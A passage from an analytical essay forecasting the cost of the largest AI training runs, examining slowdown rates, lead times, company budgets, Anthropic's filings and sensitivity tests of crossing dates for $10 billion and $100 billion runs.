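| Constant rate, no slowdown | 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Steady lengthening, 1.5 months a year (Scharre) | 2026 | 2032 | 2041 | 2054 |
| Lower constant rate, 0.3 OOMs a year | 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | 2036 |
| Lower constant rate, 0.2 OOMs a year | 2028 | 2033 | 2038 | 2043 |
| Switch in 2030 to doubling every 8 years | 2025 | 2028 | 2038 | 2065 |
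| Cap at 1% of GDP, no other slowdown | 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | 2071 |
| Doubling every two years after $1 billion, then the cap (Cotra) | 2025 | 2032 | 2038 | 2071 |
| Fading growth, half-life of 8 years | 2026 | 2030 | 2038 | never |
| Fading growth, half-life of 4.5 years | 2027 | 2042 | never | never |

The forms agree to within about three years on the date of the $1 billion run. For $10 billion, all but the last row give dates between 2028 and 2033. The dates differ widely at $100 billion. For $1 trillion, the earliest date is 2033, and at least one form never reaches that cost.

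Four rows put the $100 billion run in 2038, but they aren't four independent forecasts. The eight-year half-life is only an example. A half-life of 6.5 years would give 2049, and one of 10 years would give 2035. The switching row gives 2038 only because the switch comes at the start of 2030. Cottier chose 0.2 OOMs a year partly out of deference to Cotra, so the Cottier and Cotra rows aren't independent of each other.

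The four projections also differ in how fast costs are rising in 2038: 58% a year at the lower constant rate, 41% in Cotra's version, 22% with fading growth and 9% after the switch. A company planning its next cluster would care more about that growth rate than about the shared date. A training run two years later would cost about $250 billion at the lower constant rate and about $120 billion after the switch.

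## Finding evidence for the rate of slowdown

Existing estimates of past costs are too scattered to show a taper as gentle as Scharre's, so they can't be used to estimate k. The alternative is to estimate how fast each constraint that might slow growth, such as construction delays, the practical length of a training run and the money available, would lengthen the doubling period. Some would lengthen it gradually, as Scharre's rule does, while others would lengthen it once or stop growth altogether.

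### Lead times

The best argument for a gradual slowdown is based on lead times, the time between planning an AI project and releasing the finished model. Epoch AI argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They pay for a smaller increase, perhaps tenfold, and wait to see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next increase. The longer the lead time, the longer they wait. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

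Lead times grow with the size of the investment because larger projects run into slower kinds of work:

| What the developer needs | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
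| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A straight line through these points rises by about a year for every tenfold increase in investment, which is also Epoch AI's best guess. But the rise is uneven. The hundredfold increase from $30 million to $3 billion adds about a year and a half, while the tenfold increase from $30 billion to $300 billion adds two and a half years. Lead times also vary a lot between projects. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years.

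Epoch AI applies the estimate to OpenAI, which in 2025 probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

The article doesn't give a rate of lengthening, but the two dates allow a reconstruction. Suppose that each 2.2-fold increase takes one year at first, and that this time grows by a year for every tenfold increase in the stock of compute. If x is the growth in OOMs since mid-2025, the time taken in years is

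t = (x + x²/2) / 0.342

where 0.342 is log10(2.2). Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.82 OOMs. That takes 10.2 years and ends in late 2035, which agrees with the published date.

In this reconstruction, the doubling period of OpenAI's stock rises from 10.5 months to about 30, so k averages 1.9 months a year. k starts at 3.6 and falls to 1.3 because the stock takes longer each time to reach the next size at which lead times increase. Epoch AI's main estimate is about a year per tenfold increase, but it adds that the effect could be weaker and suggests four months instead of eight. Eight months gives an average k of 1.5, which happens to be Scharre's figure, and four months gives 0.9.

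The argument concerns a company's whole stock of compute, so Epoch AI expects that developers could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of that stock. The cost of the largest training run could therefore keep growing at its present rate for a while after growth in total spending slows.

A more serious problem is that the argument assumes investors wait for results, which some companies are not doing in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases at the end of September. A company that orders years ahead can have several generations of hardware on order at once, so long lead times delay the first delivery without slowing the growth that follows. OpenAI's compute spending was also on course to triple in 2026, whereas Epoch AI had expected its growth to slow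 from 2.2x.

Lead times may start to matter more for companies that have so far rented data centres. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own. This would expose it to construction delays that its landlords used to handle.

### The practical length of a run

Training costs have grown partly because runs last longer. Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, studied 38 large language models for Epoch AI and found that training time had grown 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. This can't continue for long, because a competitor who starts later gets better chips and better algorithms.

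A short calculation gives the best length. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date, D years from now, and that the useful work a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g. If the run starts after s years, the work it completes is proportional to

e^(gs) × (D − s)

Waiting raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product is largest when D − s, the length of the run, equals 1/g.

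The length of the longest sensible training run depends almost entirely on what counts as progress. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* sets out the case with hardware progress alone, where the growth rate g is 0.281 and the limit is 42.6 months. Emberson and Edelman also include algorithmic progress. With price-performance improving 1.35x a year and algorithms 3x, g is ln 1.35 + ln 3, or 1.40, and the limit is 8.6 months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), was 14–15 months.

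On the present trend, training runs reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, a page from a preview version of its website, assumes a one-year limit and gives a date of March 2029. The page is less reliable than the published analysis, and it gives two different 90% intervals for the date, 2028 to 2030 and 2026 to 2036. The 8.6-month and one-year limits are compatible, since the formula gives about a year if algorithms improve only 2x a year, the bottom of the range that Emberson and Edelman consider.

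Once training runs stop getting longer, cost growth falls by a factor of 1.4, from 3.4x to 2.4x a year, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. Cost then doubles every 12 / log2(5 / (1.49 × 1.4)), or 9.5, months instead of every 6.9 months.

The preview page's own trends, with compute growth falling from 4.8x to 3.2x a year, give a larger step, from 7.1 months to 10.9.

This limit gives a reason for the doubling period to lengthen once, but not again afterwards. Spread over the three years from 2026 to 2029, the increase amounts to a k of 0.9, but a forecaster who extends that rate to 2040 counts the same limit several times. The increase may also be small. Emberson and Edelman attribute about a third of all compute growth since 2018 to longer runs, but 1.4x a year accounts for only about a fifth of the recent growth of 5x a year.

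Developers can respond by using more chips, either by building larger clusters faster or by linking several sites. The run then costs as much as a longer run on fewer chips would have, so cost growth doesn't slow. Developers can only do this if they have enough chips.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes an earlier pause in the growth of pre-training runs partly to a lack of chips. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000. A run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have needed 800,000 for months. The other cause was that researchers found cheaper ways to turn compute into better performance. The largest runs stopped growing for a time even though the companies' total spending kept rising, so the largest runs can grow more slowly or more quickly than total spending.

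### What companies can afford

In early 2024, Scharre argued that cost growth would taper because a large company could spend at most tens of billions of dollars a year on training. Scharre based this limit on what such companies were already spending. Meta's capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) was $32 billion in 2022, and Amazon's was $59 billion, including its warehouses. Meta had also spent $36 billion over four years on metaverse research with no immediate return. Scharre thought a company could raise a similar sum each year for training if the payoff was large enough, but that anything more would have to come from governments.

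That limit is already out of date. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and Meta $135–145 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Together with Google and Microsoft, they expect to spend $720–740 billion, and in the third quarter they spent 84% more than a year earlier. All four have indicated they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks they will likely spend a combined $1 trillion.

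The growth rate of capital expenditure is more useful to a forecaster than its level. From 2022 to 2026, capital expenditure grew about 1.4x a year at both Amazon and Meta, so the amount a large company can spend has been doubling roughly every two years. The cost of the largest training run has been doubling every seven to ten months. That cost can grow faster than the budget only by taking a larger share of it, so its doubling period must eventually rise towards that of the budget. If budgets keep doubling every 25 months and the doubling period for run costs rises from 7 months in 2026 to match by 2035, it lengthens by about 2 months a year.

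Spending has recently grown faster than that, by 84% a year, which means doubling every 14 months. But the companies are running out of their own money to fund it. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, was $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. At Amazon, Google and Meta it was negative in the latest quarter. Raising spending from $730 billion to $1 trillion would take another $270 billion, more than four times their combined free cash flow, so the companies would have to earn or borrow most of it. Even that would be a rise of only 37%, which corresponds to doubling every 26 months.

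Predictions that the money will run out have a poor record so far. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Deutsche Bank had warned that growth in technology spending could not last, and that the consultancy Bain had estimated that AI revenue would fall $800 billion short of what was needed to pay for the computing. Spending then rose another 84% in a year. This means that a revenue gap can persist for some time before spending slows, though it doesn't refute Bain's estimate, which concerned revenue.

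### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic is a better test than Amazon or Google because AI is its whole business. It filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026 and amended the filing in November to add its third-quarter results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports the main figures. Revenue for the quarter was $16.96 billion, more than in the first half of the year, and the net loss was $23.3 billion. Commitments to buy or lease came to $895.4 billion, which excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments.

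Most of Anthropic's net loss was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, so the loss is weak evidence about whether Anthropic can afford its computers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter. Growth also slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Even so, growth of 47% a quarter compounds to 4.7x a year, which is faster than training costs are growing.

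Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised from investors, of which $131 billion remains unspent. Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it can honour them only if revenue keeps growing quickly. If revenue growth slows, Anthropic will have trouble paying its existing bills and seems unlikely to order a larger cluster.

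### From a company's budget to a single run

Converting a company's total into the cost of one run takes three shares:

cost of largest run = yearly compute spending × R&D share × final runs' share of R&D × largest run's share of final runs

The first two shares are the ones used earlier for Anthropic, two-thirds and 10–23%. The last is a guess. If the largest run accounts for half the cost of all final runs in a year, it accounts for 3–8% of the company's yearly compute spending.

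| Yearly compute spending | Largest run |
|---|---|
| $50 billion (OpenAI's plan for 2026) | $1.7–3.8 billion |
| $90 billion (Anthropic's commitments, if spread evenly over ten years) | $3–7 billion |
| $1.3–3 trillion | $100 billion |

These figures use the prices companies pay, which include cloud providers' profits. Assuming the usual ratio, amortised costs would be about half as much. For OpenAI in 2026, that gives $0.8–1.9 billion, which is more than the $500 million starting cost suggested earlier, though the ranges overlap.

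With these shares, even $895 billion of commitments would not be enough to fund a $100 billion training run. A company would have to spend more each year than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft now spend together, and possibly several times more. The headlines about trillion-dollar spending are therefore compatible with Scharre's dates.

These shares can change, though. A company that put half of its R&D compute into one run would need to spend only $300 billion a year to fund a $100 billion run. Because the run's share can rise, a slowdown in budgets may not appear in run costs at first. If a budget grows 1.84x a year while the run grows 3.4x, the run's share almost doubles every year and takes about three years to go from 3% of the budget to 20%. After that, the share has much less room to grow, because experiments and customers need the rest.

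### OpenAI's own forecast

A company's internal plans are another source of evidence, because they show how much growth the people who will pay for it expect. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast from OpenAI's plans in four steps:

1. They estimated OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings for the early years and Epoch AI's data for the later ones. The figures include training and experiments but leave out serving customers.
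2. They converted dollars into FLOP by running the method of Cottier and colleagues backwards. This takes guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them.
3. For the years to 2030, they took OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 pace.
4. After 2030, they let compute keep growing at the rate forecast for 2029–2030.

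The resulting compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028, then switches to a slower rate. Step 4 fixes this second rate permanently, so the forecast contains no lengthening after 2030 and can't provide a value for k.

Whitfill and colleagues studied how a slowdown would affect AI's "time horizon", the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In their model, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth also halves time horizon growth. Under the slowdown, they project a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

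Those dates give a rough idea of how severe the slowdown is. If it starts in 2028, progress that would have taken one or two years takes five or six, so growth falls to between a sixth and two-fifths of its earlier rate. Whitfill and colleagues note that compute and time horizon had been growing at nearly the same pace, doubling about every seven months. At the reduced rate, compute would double every 18 to 42 months. Better chips alone would double it every 20 to 25 months, which leaves little or no growth in spending. Two rounded dates can't give a precise estimate, but they imply a much more sudden and severe slowdown than anything in Scharre's taper.

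OpenAI's spending plan may not be reliable evidence of a slowdown. The last years of a company's plan are usually the least considered, and executives have little reason to promise investors spending that they can't yet justify. OpenAI can also revise the plan whenever revenue allows. Whitfill and colleagues call their scenario primarily illustrative, and their model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development without more compute.

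### Nesov's argument about funding

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, reaches a similar date from the price of hardware. The argument follows the cost of a frontier training system, meaning the whole cluster:

| Year | System | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Same trend continued | $140 billion |
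| 2030 | Same trend continued | $770 billion |

Costs in this table grow 2.35x a year, doubling every 9.7 months, the same as Scharre's figure. Nesov considers $140 billion "borderline plausible" and thinks $770 billion probably can't happen unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, funding stops growing around 2029, and compute then grows only as fast as chips improve, 1.4x a year instead of 3.55x. In that scenario, training compute rises about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028 but takes another 22 years to rise that much again.

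These are cluster prices, and by the earlier ratios a training run costs 5–9% as much. A $140 billion system therefore implies a run costing $7–12 billion, and a $770 billion system implies one costing $39–68 billion. If Nesov is right about funding, a $10 billion run is possible around 2028, but a $100 billion run isn't possible without the commercial success.

Nesov's second reason for developers to stop is that text is running out. Training a model most efficiently on a $140 billion system would take about 1,400 trillion tokens (fragments of words), if the model used the sparse design now common. Recent open models have used up to 40 trillion. Developers can repeat the same text about five times with little loss, and perhaps 15 times with some benefit, but they would still not have enough. They could train on video or put the compute into reinforcement learning instead. If those return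 less, the largest runs become harder to justify, even for a company that can pay for them.

One reader objected that competition could remove most of Nvidia's profit and cut the cost of a data centre by 30–60%. Nesov replied that this would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another reader expected compute to keep growing 1.56x a year, because chip production would continue to expand. Both objections concern compute more than cost, since cheaper chips increase what a fixed budget can buy without increasing the budget.

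The events of 2026 are more direct evidence about Nesov's condition. Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion, about the price of the 2028 system, and its commitments exceed the price of the 2030 one, though they cover many systems over many years. Its revenue is also growing at a rate that would have seemed implausible when Nesov wrote. This makes a stop in 2029 less likely than it looked in 2025, though it isn't yet the transformative success that a $770 billion cluster would require.

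### Power supply and agreed limits

Electricity limits spending mainly through the time it takes to add supply. According to Epoch AI, the largest American power plants, of 100 to 1,000 megawatts, have taken two to six years to build, and leading clusters are growing beyond that size. A shortage of sites can hold back spending even when companies have the money. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity, but this is a small delay so far, at about 3% of the year's total.

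AI companies could also agree to limit development. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, since the company wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. An agreement would probably stop growth at a chosen level or date. A forecaster who expects one should model it as a cap with its own probability rather than raise k, which would slow growth even in scenarios without an agreement.

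### Reasons growth might not slow

Most of the constraints above loosen if AI earns enough. Scharre wrote in 2024 that companies might spend beyond tens of billions of dollars if their AI revenue permitted it, but left this out of the projection. Anthropic's revenue has so far grown faster than the cost of training, and Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If revenue keeps pace with training costs, a training run won't take a larger share of revenue, and k could stay near zero for years.

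By the same figures, revenue growth also has to slow down soon, unless AI is transforming the economy. At 4.7x a year, revenue would go from $68 billion to more than $1.4 trillion in two years, and to almost $7 trillion in three. A $10 billion run depends on revenue growing quickly for another two or three years, which seems quite likely. The growth would have to continue for longer to support a $100 billion run, and the case for that is weaker.

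Governments could pay instead, either by running their own project or by subsidising a few companies, as some already do with chip factories. Scharre's precedents include the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the B-29 bomber (about $45 billion in 2022 dollars) and the American response to COVID-19 (about $4.6 trillion over two years). Scharre considers hundreds of billions a year possible for the largest governments, and a trillion possible in an emergency. Government funding would make the timing of costs depend on politics. A war or a rival's breakthrough could bring a $100 billion run forward by years, which no formula for k would predict.

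A third possibility is that AI speeds up AI research. According to Mowshowitz, this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the filing warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. If AI systems can turn compute into research progress faster than people can, compute becomes more valuable and companies have reason to buy more. Automation could also shorten lead times, through robots on building sites or better-designed projects, though Epoch AI considers this very speculative. One economic model, GATE, implies that investing $25 trillion in AI today would be optimal, but Epoch AI finds this result dubious.

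But faster research could also limit the cost of the largest runs. If algorithms improved 10x a year instead of 3x, the formula for run length would give a limit of 4.6 months instead of 8.6, because a run started later with better algorithms would overtake an earlier one sooner. Shorter runs cost less, other things equal. Companies might also move compute from final runs to experiments, where automated researchers would use it. Total spending would then rise quickly while the cost of the largest run rose slowly or not at all.

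### Choosing a value for k

The constraints don't determine a single value of k, because they limit different things. Lead times and budgets limit a company's total spending, but the projection is for the cost of one training run. That cost must have the same doubling period as total spending only once the run's share of the total stops rising.

From this, we can estimate k by assuming a doubling period of 7 months at the start of 2026 and calculating how fast it has to lengthen to match total spending by a given date.

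| What limits total spending | Doubling period to match | Date | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead times grow 12 months per tenfold increase | 30 months | late 2035 | 2.4 |
| Lead times grow 8 months per tenfold increase | 23 months | early 2034 | 2.0 |
| Lead times grow 4 months per tenfold increase | 17 months | mid-2032 | 1.5 |
| Budgets grow 1.4x a year | 25 months | 2035 (assumed) | 2.0 |

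The first three rows use the dates when OpenAI's stock of compute reaches $1 trillion in the reconstruction above. If a run's share stopped rising earlier, k would have to be higher, because there would be less time to reach the same doubling period.

Scharre's 1.5 is at the low end of this range, but Scharre also started from a longer doubling period, 9.7 months. The evidence better supports a k of about 2 for a projection that starts at 7 months in 2026. It isn't strong enough to rule out values as low as zero, which would apply if revenue keeps up with costs, or as high as nearly 4, the pace at which lead times would slow OpenAI at first. The limit on run length also fits within this range, since its step of 2.6 months is less than the increase that a k of 2 produces in two years.

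Nesov's scenario and OpenAI's forecast both have costs growing at close to their present pace until 2028 or 2029 and hardly at all afterwards. No value of k can represent that stop. A higher k would make growth too slow over the next few years and still leave costs rising in the 2030s, so the stop needs a separate projection that switches from one growth rate to the other.

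## Testing how far the dates move when the assumptions change

A tapered projection has three inputs: the starting cost C0, the starting doubling period T0 and the rate k at which the doubling period lengthens. Changing one input while holding the others fixed shows how much a crossing date depends on it. The calculations below use the formula for steady lengthening, t = (T0/k) × (e^(kN/12) − 1), where N is the number of doublings between the starting cost and the target. Each result is the calendar year in which the crossing falls.

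### Changing the rate of lengthening

The table keeps Scharre's $50 million start in 2022 and his 9.7 months, and varies only k.

| k (months per year) | Years to $10 billion | Years to $100 billion | Doubling period on reaching $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 (2028) | 8.9 (2030) | 9.7 months |
| 0.5 | 7.3 (2029) | 11.2 (2033) | 15 months |
| 1 | 8.6 (2030) | 14.5 (2036) | 24 months |
| 1.5 | 10.3 (2032) | 19.0 (2041) | 38 months |
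| 2 | 12.5 (2034) | 25.3 (2047) | 60 months |
| 2.5 | 15.2 (2037) | 34.2 (2056) | 95 months |
| 3 | 18.6 (2040) | 46.9 (2068) | 150 months |

Raising k from 1 to 2 delays the $10 billion run by about four years and the $100 billion run by about eleven. The second delay is longer, although the target is only 3.3 doublings further away, because k multiplies the number of doublings inside an exponential. Adding 1 to k multiplies e^(kN/12) by e^(N/12), which is 1.9 for the 7.64 doublings to $10 billion and 2.5 for the 10.97 doublings to $100 billion. The formula also divides by k, which offsets part of this increase, but little of it when k is large. The step from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 2.7 years with no slowdown and 28 years when k is 3.

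Scharre tests this himself in an appendix, with tapers of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5 months a year. He lists projected costs, not crossing dates:

| k | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.3 billion | $16 billion | $90 billion | $400 billion |
| 1 | $1.6 billion | $7 billion | $30 billion | $80 billion |
| 1.5 | $1.2 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion |
| 2.5 | $800 million | $2 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion |

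The formula reproduces all of these to within rounding. The highest figure is about three times the lowest in 2027 and fifty times the lowest in 2036.

That spread affects one of his main conclusions. He takes $20 billion as the limit for a private company and finds that large companies can afford tapered costs until the mid-2030s. Costs pass $20 billion in 2034 with k at 1.5, but in 2030, 2032 and 2041 with the other tapers in his appendix. The mid-2030s date is therefore the result for one arbitrary value of k, which a reader of only the body of his report could easily miss.

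His conclusion about compute is much less sensitive to the slowdown. If price-performance keeps doubling every 2.1 years, training compute reaches 1,000 times GPT-4's in late 2027 with no slowdown and in late 2030 with a k of 2.5. The same change in k moves the $100 billion date by 25 years.

### Changing the starting doubling period

T0 is the easiest input to test because the time to reach any cost target is proportional to it, whatever the value of k. With k at 1.5, Scharre's 95% interval for T0 of 7.3 to 13.5 months puts the $10 billion run between 2029 and 2036, and the $100 billion run between 2036 and 2048.

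He applies this interval to the constant-rate projection in another appendix. A training run in 2036 would cost $400 trillion at the fast end and $280 billion at the slow end, a 1,400-fold difference. But the date of the $10 billion run ranges only from 2027 to 2031. He concludes that uncertainty about growth moves milestones by only one to three years in either direction.

That is right for the constant rate and the cost levels he lists, which stop at $20 billion, but not for the taper. Under the taper, the same interval brings the $100 billion run forward by nearly five years or delays it by more than seven, because the same percentage error amounts to more years in a 19-year wait than in a six-year wait.

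The test also involves an unstated choice about what to hold fixed as T0 varies. Holding k at 1.5 months a year means that a shorter doubling period lengthens by a larger percentage. The alternative is to treat the slowdown as a percentage and hold k/T0 fixed, at about 15% a year for Scharre's figures. The $100 billion date then ranges from 2033 to 2059, which is more than twice as wide as the range with k fixed. Neither choice is wrong, but an author who gives a range for T0 should specify which quantity stayed fixed.

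### Changing the starting cost

Scharre writes that cost projections are "relatively insensitive" to the initial cost, C0, since doubling it only doubles the projected cost at any later time. This is true with or without the taper, because the projected cost is C0 multiplied by a growth factor that doesn't contain C0.

An error of a factor of two in cost moves the date when costs cross a given threshold by roughly the doubling period at that time. At a constant growth rate, that period is always 9.7 months. With the taper, costs double about every three years by the time they approach $100 billion, so starting from $100 million instead of $50 million moves the $100 billion run from 2041 to 2038.

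In his appendix on starting costs, he tests $30 million, $50 million and $90 million, the range of plausible costs for GPT-4, but only at a constant growth rate. At that rate, the $100 billion date moves by just over a year, from mid-2031 to early 2030. With the taper, the same starting costs give dates of 2043, 2041 and 2038.

Doubling the starting cost, C0, brings the $100 billion run forward by three years only if the slowdown is tied to the calendar. In that case, the doubling period is 9.7 months in 2022 whatever a run costs, so a higher start removes the last and slowest doubling. If the doubling period instead depends on the size of the run, a $100 million start places costs one doubling further along the same curve, where the doubling period has already reached 11 months. The $100 billion run then arrives only ten months sooner.

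Starting from an unusual model can shift the dates more than any error in its estimated cost. Scharre notes that GPT-4 used about ten times as much compute as the median trend for large models when OpenAI trained it. He chose it because he wants to project the cost of the most expensive run, not a typical one. If an analyst started from a typical large model costing a tenth as much, or $5 million, the $100 billion run would move from 2041 to 2054 with the taper, compared with a delay of 2.7 years at a constant growth rate. That analyst would be projecting the cost of a typical large model, but both projections could be labeled "frontier training cost".

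Here are the three inputs side by side, each varied alone around Scharre's tapered projection:

| Input | Values | $10 billion run | $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of lengthening | 0.5 to 2.5 months a year | 2029–2037 | 2033–2056 |
| Starting doubling period | 7.3 to 13.5 months | 2029–2036 | 2036–2048 |
| Starting cost | $90 million to $30 million | 2030–2033 | 2038–2043 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the one for T0 is a 95% interval, the one for C0 is a 90% interval, and the values of k are just the ones he chose to plot.

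### A projection from 2026

A projection made now can start much closer to its targets. The base case takes Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost, $500 million, as the starting point for the beginning of 2026.

The table uses doubling periods of 9 and 7 months, which roughly match the older and newer growth rates given earlier, 2.4x and 3.5x a year. The last two columns keep the 7-month period and triple the starting cost.

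| k | $500 million, T0 = 9: $10 billion | $100 billion | $500 million, T0 = 7: $10 billion | $100 billion | $1.5 billion, T0 = 7: $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2029 | 2031 | 2028 | 2030 | 2027 | 2029 |
| 0.5 | 2029 | 2032 | 2028 | 2031 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 1 | 2029 | 2034 | 2029 | 2032 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 1.5 | 2030 | 2035 | 2029 | 2033 | 2027 | 2031 |
| 2 | 2030 | 2037 | 2029 | 2035 | 2028 | 2032 |
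| 3 | 2031 | 2043 | 2030 | 2039 | 2028 | 2034 |

The $10 billion run now falls between 2027 and 2031 in every cell. The date of the $100 billion run is still uncertain, but with a $500 million start and a 9-month doubling period, raising k from 0 to 3 delays it by less than 12 years, compared with 38 years in Scharre's version. Reaching $100 billion from $500 million takes a 200-fold increase, as does reaching $10 billion from his $50 million start, so the $100 billion date is now about as sensitive to k as his $10 billion date was.

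With k at 1.5, the $100 billion run moves from 2041 in the original projection to 2035 if the doubling period restarts at 9 months, or 2033 if it restarts at 7. Most of the change comes from that restart, since the doubling period in the original projection had lengthened to 15.7 months by 2026. Updating a tapered projection with a new starting cost and a new initial doubling period (T0) therefore also postpones the slowdown, and requires evidence that costs are still growing that fast.

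The starting cost of about $1.5 billion for a frontier run in 2026 comes from *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis. By 2030, the cost reaches $18 billion in its main scenario and $38 billion in a scenario with a shortage of memory chips. Compute grows 2.5x a year in both scenarios, while the cost of each operation falls 25% a year in the main one and 10% in the shortage. The cost of a run therefore grows about 1.9x a year (2.5 × 0.75) in the main scenario and 2.25x (2.5 × 0.9) in the shortage.

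These correspond to doubling periods of 13 and 10 months, with no taper. If growth continued at those rates after 2030, the $100 billion run would come in 2032 or 2031 respectively, close to several dates in the table, because the slower growth offsets the higher starting cost. Scarcer memory makes the run more expensive and brings the date forward because the scenarios hold compute growth fixed, so developers pay the higher price. If budgets were fixed instead, a shortage would leave the cost unchanged and reduce the compute used in the run.

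*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, reports projections of $1–3 billion per frontier model in late 2027, which allow a rough check on the early years. With a starting cost of $500 million and a k of 2, the formula gives about $2.2 billion if T0 is 9 months and $3.0 billion if it is 7. With a T0 of 7 months and no slowdown, it gives nearly $5 billion.

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites forecasts that supplies of energy, chips and data would allow the largest training runs to use 125 times as much compute by 2030. If that growth takes four years from the start of 2026, and price-performance improves 1.49x a year, cost rises about 25-fold, to $13 billion. The formula gives a similar figure of $12 billion for the start of 2030 when T0 is 7 months and k is 2. Because the forecasts are about what supply would allow, the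 similarity shows only that the projection is physically possible.

Changing the measure of cost can move the dates more than any choice in the table. If Anthropic's total compute spending keeps growing at the pace Epoch AI reports, it would pass $100 billion a year in the spring of 2027, well before a single training run costs that much in any row.

### Sampling all the inputs together

Varying one input at a time understates the total uncertainty because several inputs can be wrong at once, but setting all the inputs to their extremes at once overstates it. The usual remedy is Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the crossing date, and repeats this thousands of times.

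Steady lengthening first needs a ceiling on the cost of a single run. Without one, costs would eventually cross any threshold, so sampling only C0, T0 and k would give a zero chance of never crossing, whatever the evidence.

Spending figures give a rough idea of where to put such a ceiling. Fitzgerald thinks Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will likely spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. Based on the ratios between a cluster's price and a run's amortised cost, a single cluster costing that much would support a run costing $50–90 billion. If spending stalled at that level, a $100 billion run would probably never happen. Nesov doubted that funding would grow beyond a $140 billion system, which would support a run costing at least $7 billion.

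A reasonable set of inputs for the largest final run, measured by amortised cost, is:

- Starting cost: $500 million at the start of 2026, with a 90% interval of $170 million to $1.5 billion (lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve).
- Starting doubling period: a 90% interval of 6 to 10 months, also lognormal, which makes the median 7.7 months.
- Rate of lengthening: anywhere from 0 to 4 months a year, most likely 2 (a triangular distribution).
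- Ceiling: none in three-quarters of the draws. In the remaining quarter, a level between $7 billion and $90 billion, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

The procedure for each draw is then:

1. Draw C0, T0 and k, and decide whether this draw has a ceiling and where.
2. If the ceiling is below the target, record "never".
3. Otherwise calculate N = log2(target/C0) and put it into the formula for t.
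4. After the last draw, sort the results by date, with every "never" at the end, and read off the percentiles.

The chances below come from integrating numerically over these distributions, which approximates taking a very large number of random draws. They are accurate to within a percentage point or two.

| Outcome | $10 billion run | $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2030 | 48% | under 1% |
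| By the start of 2035 | 95% | 31% |
| By the start of 2040 | 96% | 59% |
| By the start of 2050 | 96% | 73% |
| After that | almost none | 2% |
| Never | 4% | 25% |

The median date for the $100 billion run is late 2037, counting the quarter of draws in which the run never happens. A common mistake is to drop those draws before taking the median. This gives late 2035, which is the median date if nothing stops the run. The 90th percentile has no date because the "never" draws make up more than 10% of the total, so a chart that shows one has left them out.

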